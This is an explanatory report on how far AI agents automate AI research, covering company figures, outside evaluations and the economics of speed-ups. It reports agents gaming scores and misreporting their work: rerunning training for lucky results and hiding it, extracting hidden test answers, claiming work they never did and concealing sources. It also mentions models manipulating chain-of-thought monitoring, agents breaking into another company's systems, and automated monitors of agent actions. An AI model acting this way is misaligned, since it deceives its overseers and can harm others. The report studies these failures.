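In interviews for the November report, researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra said where the central ideas came from. Those in post-training (the later stages, in which a company shapes how a model behaves) and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Only pre-training researchers gave Codex any credit for the ideas, and only for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae, one of them said that Codex had identified key insights. Another considered the main idea their own, but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

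Whether Codex deserves credit in the second case depends on what counts as having an idea. Some teams might thank a colleague who made the same suggestion in the acknowledgements, while others might list them as an author. The researchers were also recalling how their own successes came about, and people easily forget where a thought came from. Still, the change between two models released about eleven weeks apart is interesting, because nobody credited an agent with any central idea for the first model.

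OpenAI's researchers also said that agents were worse than people at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop", poor machine-made work that they had to review closely before using on a larger scale. One pre-training researcher claimed to be better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

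Anthropic has measured a small part of this kind of judgement. The aggregator gentic.news reports that the company compared the next step a person chose in a research session with the step its best model would have taken. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But picking the next step is much easier than picking the project. In a session on unit conversions, for example, a model might rightly suggest checking the training data for duplicates but be unable to tell whether unit conversions were worth studying.

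### OpenAI's declaration that a model is at "High"

In November 2026, about ten weeks after the intern announcement, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High level for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. This is the clearest case of a company declaring that a model had reached an AI R&D threshold. OpenAI said Astra was the first model at that level that it had released externally. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also reported the classification. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the level, although many OpenAI employees use it as their default model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

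The poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model supports this declaration only loosely, because it measured preference rather than impact. The options also didn't quite match the threshold. Infobae describes the human as an ordinary mid-career engineer, while the framework requires a "highly performant" one, and the newest internal model may have been more capable than the one OpenAI released. The sample was small compared with the 101 people who answered OpenAI's survey about giving up staff or computing power. Because the result was so lopsided, though, sample size matters less than the possibility that keen users of agents were more willing to take part.

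OpenAI used five tests for the declaration itself, which thezvi lists from the system card. In the first, the model receives the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and must find out what went wrong. In the second, it writes a small program to perform a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version. The third measures how much the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. In the fourth, the model improves an already-trained model within a fixed budget. In the fifth, it builds machine-learning systems for competition problems on which OpenAI can rank it against reference solutions.

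These five tests are much closer to real AI research than a general exam. The debugging test uses OpenAI's own failures, which are unlikely to have appeared in public training data. But none of the tests compares a team that has the model with a team that has an extra engineer, so OpenAI had to judge what the scores imply about the model's impact. thezvi thinks there are too few tests to give a great picture, but that they are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally.

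One reason to give this declaration more weight than the intern announcement is that OpenAI takes on stricter security duties when it acknowledges that a model is at High. Announcing the intern imposed no burden on it and met a public deadline. Anthropic had not declared that its own AI R&D threshold, which is much more demanding, had been reached.

### Anthropic's automation index

For what it calls a prototype R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI R&D work falls at each level of Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The project on unit conversions illustrates the upper levels. At AL3, where AI collaborates, the researcher would ask Claude for the conversions, check them, and then ask it for the training script. At AL4, where AI leads, the researcher would ask whether more worked examples reduce the errors, and Claude would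 do most of the work while the researcher supervised. At AL5, Claude would notice the errors, decide to fix them, and develop, test and deploy the fix with no person involved.

Anthropic placed 26% of the work it measured at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. None of the work reached AL5.

Such a steep rise could reflect a smaller gain in ability, because an index with a cut-off can jump when many tasks are just below it. Suppose that in February Claude could do 45% of each of a hundred similar tasks from a single general request, and that by August it could do 55%. If AL4 requires "most" of the task, the share of tasks at that level would go from zero to 100% on a gain of ten percentage points. Anthropic's work is far more varied, so the effect would be weaker, but estimating how much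 weaker would require the distribution of tasks within AL3.

The 26% also depends on what counts as a unit of work. If Claude leads nine one-hour tasks and people lead one 27-hour task, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but 25% of the hours. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures and acknowledges that there is no standard method. To make the figures comparable, Anthropic would have to fix choices such as the unit of work in advance.

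Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. As with OpenAI's classifier, a model that overrates AI work will overrate its own company's progress. The records may also leave out human work. For example, an engineer who writes "Claude did the migration" may have spent an afternoon correcting it without recording that. If Anthropic rated the August records with a newer model than the one it used for February, part of the rise could come from the change of model. Anthropic identifies the use of AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk. It could reduce this risk by having people rate a sample of the same records and publishing how often they agree with the models.

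"A human supervises" also leaves open how closely the work is checked. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. People can't watch work on that scale step by step. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system reviews the work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These systems look for dangerous behaviour and don't replace the researcher responsible for a task. But that researcher may also see only the finished result, so the supervision of work that Claude "leads" could range from careful checking to a quick look.

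### Anthropic's share of code

Another, more widely known figure from Anthropic dates from June 2026, when it announced that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted, into its own software in May. The Next Web reported this under the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but the software that a company merges includes much besides the code for training models.

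Claude's share of the code was about three times the share of AI R&D that it led a few months later. Both figures can be true because a person can decide what a program should do, reject two of Claude's attempts and accept the third. Claude then wrote all the code but did not lead the project. Counting code also gives more credit to whoever writes more of it, and an agent can produce 500 lines where an experienced programmer would have written 50.

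Anthropic says that human review of code has become its bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the unimproved part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a ten-day project and Claude reduces those five days to almost nothing, the project still takes about five days, or longer if there is more code to review.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. According to gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, though respondents had to imagine how much they would have done without the model. The same page reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points. That is higher than any of OpenAI's rates by task length, but the two companies chose different tasks and judged success differently, so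 the comparison is weak evidence of which has the better agents.

### Who checks the results

Gear Live (2026) summed up the objection to OpenAI's announcement by writing that the company "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". These steps left OpenAI free to count tasks done with help, leave out those with unclear outcomes, and choose a definition without a required success rate. The word "reached" in the announcement therefore reflects OpenAI's own judgement of what was enough, though none of this shows that the company cheated.

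OpenAI wrote that it had met the goal "according to our measurements", but it called those measurements preliminary and warned that overall progress would probably be slower than the gains in its metrics. It also published unflattering results, including the frequent interventions and the 25% success rate on one type of coding. These admissions make the underlying data more believable, but they don't replace an outside check, and headlines about the intern mostly omitted them.

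OpenAI also seems to have relied on its own assessment for the High classification. According to thezvi's account of the system card, outside organisations tested GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology and hacking, and one of them, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology where OpenAI's own tests had found little progress. The account mentions no outside evaluator for self-improvement. An outside evaluation of self-improvement would be useful, since Sequitur reached a different conclusion from OpenAI on biology.

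Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the automation index. How useful this is will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, it could at least disclose whether a finding depended heavily on evidence that the company had redacted. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

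## What controlled and independent tests of AI research ability found

Company records describe tasks that a company's own researchers chose for their agents. Between June and November 2026, several groups published outside tests, in which somebody else chose the task, set the budget and graded the result. The agents usually handled the programming well and the research poorly, and their reports often made the work look better than it was. The agents did best when a program could score each attempt quickly.

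### Inventing a new training method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether AI models can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 9 October 2026) summarised the first results. The test used for comparison a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had no prior exposure to that paper.

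Epoch gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one graphics processor, and blocked internet access to stop them looking up the answer. Each model had to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the training, analyse the results, and continue until it succeeded or gave up. Epoch measured the improvement as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 53.5 would get 35%.

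On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, which inflates the result if the extra time isn't counted. Epoch therefore compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only gains within the task's scope. That left 15%, or a score of 51.5 in the example. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

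Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 had reported one. Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. The same method scores a little differently each time because training involves chance. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the typical run. In the example above, a method that does nothing would then appear to produce a gain as large as Sol's entire adjusted gain.

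The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some measurements, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a model pursues the score instead of the goal behind it, but they don't claim to know how much of it was deliberate.

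Newer models that came out while Epoch was finishing the work had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data, so for them the test became one of carrying out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than any other model, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO when describing its method, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the paper's score, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

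InnovationEval is so far based on a single paper, which reports a success. Human teams who started from nothing with the same budget might often fail to match it too. The 15% shows that the models fell well short of one good result, but without such teams for comparison, it doesn't measure how far they are from an ordinary researcher. Owen and Bye also write that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

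### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used for grading.

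METR then had to decide how to count these attempts, and its estimate of the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on that decision.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

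Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds three times and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats the other four times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. Discarding the four cheating attempts gives a rate of 50%, but leaves only six results. In METR's case, discarding such attempts left no data on several of the long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

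METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further and placed Sol below the High threshold as well. Even a reliable figure of 270 hours would not have settled whether Sol could do AI research, because METR's tasks are software problems with clear success criteria.

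The evaluation was also not fully independent of OpenAI. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Open questions from working scientists

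*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents had six days to answer them and write a paper, which the original authors then graded as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The original papers were unpublished, so agents couldn't find the answers online. The reviewers had also already spent months on the same questions.

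One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table differ from the data a model was prepared for. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 each to spend on the model and a separate budget for graphics processors. The reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 ("reject") and the other paper a 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

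With almost no technical help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This was better than the team's collaborators had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

The agents ran into difficulties when their early experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half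 of their model budget unspent.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a different approach.

Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The difference from Epoch's results may come from the set-up, because the team had specifically instructed the main agent to double-check its subordinates' work and there was no automatic score to inflate.

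The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its chosen solution on a larger scale. It also made no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The team published the reviews so that others can judge. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team reports spending over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and describes failures too specific to be easily explained by a reviewer's taste.

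They couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. If Epoch used the same restricted version, its result for Fable 5 may understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with the underlying model.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine AI systems on 15 open problems. Most come from quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. A few involve machine learning for scientific use, but none are AI R&D, so the results bear on automated AI research only indirectly. Ten scientists, most with ties to American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The AI systems received those conditions in full, along with the original paper, its code and its data. The systems had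 no time limit, and the researchers could restart an unfinished attempt up to five times.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some of this resulted from careless checking. For example, Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its experiments, then used that program's list to check for completion, so the check showed 41 out of 41 runs complete even though the four were missing.

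The zero is partly due to strict marking. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, met about 84% of the conditions for content and completeness. If a problem had twenty conditions and Astra had an independent 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all twenty only about 3% of the time. Many failures also concerned documentation, with 128 papers lacking adequate files or records, compared with 83 that missed the scientific targets. When the researchers lowered the pass mark to 90% of the conditions, Astra reached the scientists' standard for success on four of the 15 problems.

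Astra, one of the AI models being tested, marked every system's work, including its own. Inc. Russia reports that human scientists agreed with its marks on the direction of the research in every case, but with its marks on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. The integrity results are probably more reliable than the quality results, since comparing a number in a paper with a number in a log takes less scientific judgement. Astra passed the integrity check on 11 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six systems on none.

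### Papers on questions that agents chose

In an experiment on the research platform alphaXiv, people selected broad themes and AI agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, according to Times Higher Education. The 936 agents belonged to 35 laboratories and produced 936 studies between 19 August and 12 November, in areas that included post-training and the inner workings of language models. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian account of the results, two AI judges then scored 202 of these papers and comparable human preprints with the authorship hidden.

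| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Despite the small gap in novelty, 89% of the human papers in the study introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, agents tended to work on small models that anyone can download and on minor variations of existing benchmarks.

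The high scores for rigour deserve caution, because a judge who reads only a paper can't tell whether its code works. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that in 156 cases, important criticisms led to a rerun of the code and a comparison with the data, which overturned the main conclusion in 77 of them. These cases had already attracted serious criticism, so the result doesn't mean that half of all the agents' papers were wrong. We also don't know how the human preprints would have fared under the same check. Still, the result makes it hard to accept the 9.02 as a measure of how sound the experiments were. The laboratories also self-reported how much people had intervened, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

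Human reviewers have also given good scores to work by agents. The best-known case is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that the developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. One paper, which found that a promising technique did not help neural networks learn, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Those scores would probably have been enough for acceptance, but the developers withdrew the paper as planned.

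This was an achievement for a system that did the scientific work without human changes, but the standard for acceptance was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the developers acknowledge that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also chose which of the system's papers to submit. Even without that selection, a system whose papers each had a 40% chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted 78% of the time.

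Peer review is also an unreliable measure of research quality. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Reviewers may miss errors in the underlying work, too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found invented numerical results in its manuscripts, as well as conclusions that its experiments didn't support.

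Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, avoided selective reporting by publishing all five final runs. In each, an agent chose a question within an area Fujimura had set. It then used a laptop, with no human research input, to produce a revised paper whose results others can recompute. AI reviewers judged all five to be at or near workshop level, but they read only the papers, so their verdict has the same weakness as the rigour scores on alphaXiv.

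### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of automated AI research. The Indian Express dates the paper to 28 August and gives an earlier title that included the word "reliably". The test was controlled, but it was not independent because two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

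The agents had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

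The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, or (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline) on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, so an agent couldn't do well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others. Shares of 50%, 50% and 8% have an ordinary average of 36% but a geometric mean of 27%, and a zero on any benchmark makes the whole score zero. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

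The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because each top method was the best of roughly 150. The scores are noisy, so the best one is bound to be partly luck, and that luck wouldn't normally carry over to a different set of benchmarks.

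Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human participants were paid $150.

The contest was far from equal, because people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, which suggests that many ideas needed adjustments that people had no chance to make. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison, and instead take it as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale that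 people can't match.

Another of their experiments comes closer to AI improving its own successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The audit covered only the behaviours Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, so it can't show that the early version was nearly as well aligned in general as the released one.

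### Why a clear score makes such a difference

Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected ran on the same model, so the difference in outcome must come largely from the tasks and the set-up.

When an agent's results are scored, it doesn't need good judgement about which idea to try, because it can try 150 and keep the best. A bad idea wastes half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving some agents a human researcher's idea to start from. Across 30 runs of each kind, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

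An agent with an open question has to judge whether an experiment has answered it. When a small test of a new detector fails, the idea may be wrong or the test may have been too weak, and the agent has no metric to tell which. The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly took weak tests as proof that their ideas were wrong. They failed at deciding what evidence would be enough and when to start again. Choosing a topic wasn't the main difficulty, since people had supplied the question and the agents had come up with reasonable hypotheses.

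*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on "fuzzy" tasks, where neither people nor agents can easily check the work, can look convincing and still contain serious errors that everyone misses. A benchmark gives people something to check the work against, but it doesn't remove this risk.

InnovationEval shows that a clear score isn't enough for agents to succeed. Epoch's agents had a clear score and about forty times as much computing time as Chen and colleagues' agents used to train their 150 methods for fixing a single fault. But Epoch asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one, while Chen and colleagues started from small models with known faults and accepted familiar remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods from Chen and colleagues' agents used variations of the same basic approach.

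The two teams also handled cheating differently. Chen and colleagues' agents reran unchanged methods to get a lucky score, which accounted for most of the 39 cases of cheating the team found among 1,601 attempts. These cases did little damage because the team had kept one benchmark hidden and used a second AI system to check every attempt for cheating. Anyone who uses a score to guide agents needs similar precautions.

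How much these results matter for AI R&D depends on how much of it resembles each kind of task, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know. Some AI R&D work clearly suits agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's statement that, from a brief prompt, Sol identified training settings, selected graphics processors and ran the post-training script for a smaller model in the same family. This was valuable work on a real product, though Sol used a script that already existed.

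### What the developers can say in reply

OpenAI could fairly answer that these tests cover few tasks and use models it has since replaced. It could also object that the tests have agents work unsupervised for days, while its intern works under human direction.

Using only two projects seriously limits what the shadow evaluations can show. An agent that could complete 30% of such projects would still fail both about half the time. Kirgis and colleagues can therefore rule out an agent that usually succeeds, but not one that succeeds often enough to be useful.

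The age of the tested models also matters, though less than it might seem. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra when it announced its intern. Astra did better than its predecessor in both tests that included it, with a large lead on integrity, but it still didn't match the SDPO paper or fully satisfy any of the scientists in *Into the Unknown*. Epoch and the Carnegie Mellon team published their results before GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so their results don't cover it.

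The strongest part of the reply is its point about human direction. A supervisor who checked on the agent on the second day of a shadow evaluation could have told it to find better data and return to its original idea. Few people would expect an intern to produce a NeurIPS paper alone in six days. These tests are therefore much better evidence about OpenAI's goal for 2028, an automated AI researcher, than about the intern. They are also reasonably consistent with the November success rates from OpenAI, which wrote that people were still central to AI development.

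Human direction doesn't prevent misleading reports, however. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* chose the problems and wrote down what they wanted, but most of the papers still misdescribed the work behind them. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up for Epoch, so a researcher who read only that document would have had no reason to look for them.

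## Does more work by agents mean faster AI progress?

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their agents could all be correct without AI models improving any faster. Agents could take over most of the work at both companies while new models still arrived on the old schedule, each no bigger an advance than the last. The dispute is mainly about how much the agents' work improves the finished models. Few people involved deny that agents do a great deal of work.

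In its November report, OpenAI lists three outputs of its research: lines of code changed, experiments run, and the company's score on a capability index. The first two measure research activity, and only the index measures the models. TechRadar points out that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

### Why speeding up most of the work may not be enough

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites to explain its backlog of code review, can be written as a formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

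speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents take over 80 of them and work ten times as fast (p = 0.8, s = 10). Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. If agents take over only half the work, the project can't be more than twice as fast, however fast the agents are.

If agents automate a share p of the work, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − p), so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few. Raising p from 50% to 60% increases the maximum from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases the maximum from 10 to 20. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones. This is one reason why slow results so far don't discourage people who expect an intelligence explosion.

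The formula gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's automation index might imply. If Claude took no time to do the 26% of AI R&D that it leads, and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. But people and Claude collaborate on roughly another 65%. If Claude makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the collaborative work 1.5 times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 1.8. If it makes the collaborative work three times as fast instead, the overall speed-up is about 3. The result depends mostly on how much Claude speeds up the collaborative work, which the index doesn't measure.

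Commercial software offers a parallel. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than the number of software releases. Somebody still has to decide what a product should do, test it and approve it, and faster coding does little to shorten those steps. The parallel is imperfect because releases vary in size, but AI models also have to go through many steps besides coding before they are released to the public.

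### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that steps happen one after another, but researchers can start a second project while agents work on the first. In the 100-hour example, each project still takes 28 hours from start to finish but needs only 20 hours of the researcher's time. A researcher who is never idle could finish five times as many projects as before, which is the maximum for p = 0.8. This way of working is already common at OpenAI, where by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

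The formula also treats the list of tasks as fixed. When experiments become easier to run, researchers run some that they would once have skipped, probably because they expected to learn less from them. The amount of work then grows faster than its value. But changing the tasks can also help. With enough trial and error, as in the work on alignment failures, agents can automate a step that they couldn't do the way people do it.

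Some of the additional work isn't meant to make models more capable. According to the same Russian account, the documented working time of OpenAI's staff on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. This work may be very valuable, but one wouldn't expect it to raise a capability score.

A shortage of computing power is harder to get around. If an experiment needs a week on the cluster, an agent that writes the code in a minute instead of a day saves only a day. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Building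 more data centres takes time, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

It is unclear how tight this limit is. A well-designed experiment can teach researchers as much as three careless ones, so good judgement can partly replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far labour and computing power can substitute for each other in AI research.

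### The case that progress has sped up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that progress has become "drastically faster". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also treats rapid progress as a present concern in his essay "An Alien Mind", which OpenAI published on the same day as the intern announcement. According to Kahn, he wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is keeping people part of the process, rather than "getting there". Both men know their companies' unpublished results. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, which a company trying to impress investors would have little obvious reason to want.

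Pachocki's essay also gives a reason to expect slower progress. One of OpenAI's main ways to check a model's intentions is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Newer models can manipulate this text, or complete complex tasks without producing any. Pachocki therefore expects general AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI has already had a similar delay. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to deploy. More productive agents would have shortened that pause only if they had helped to make the training safer.

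Anthropic tested how much faster Claude could make a piece of training code run, and Claude made it 52 times as fast. Training code is central to AI R&D, and anyone with the code can easily verify the result by timing it. The result is good evidence that Claude can find and remove inefficiencies in this kind of program.

A 52-fold speedup on this test doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. If code can be made 52 times as fast without changing the result, about 98% of its running time was wasted (1 − 1/52). A company that spends heavily on training has probably removed most such waste from its own code. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. The test also supplies the goal and the score, so it doesn't measure whether Claude would have chosen a worthwhile problem.

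METR tested six AI models on code that was already highly optimised. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave the models a version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 to spend, but the models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

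This contrast with the 52-fold result is informative but a little unfair to the agents. METR estimated that each further 1% increase in speed had taken people about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. At that price, $10,000 of human work would buy only about a 4% increase, so an agent as cost-effective as the human contributors would also have made a small contribution. METR considers its cost estimate very uncertain.

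*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, the easiest improvements. If so, the first agents to work on a problem may bring a quick gain that further agents can't repeat.

### Whether progress can feed on itself

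Whether each better model speeds up work on the next matters more than a single jump in speed. Cunningham and eight other economists calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for "self-sustaining acceleration", their term for progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

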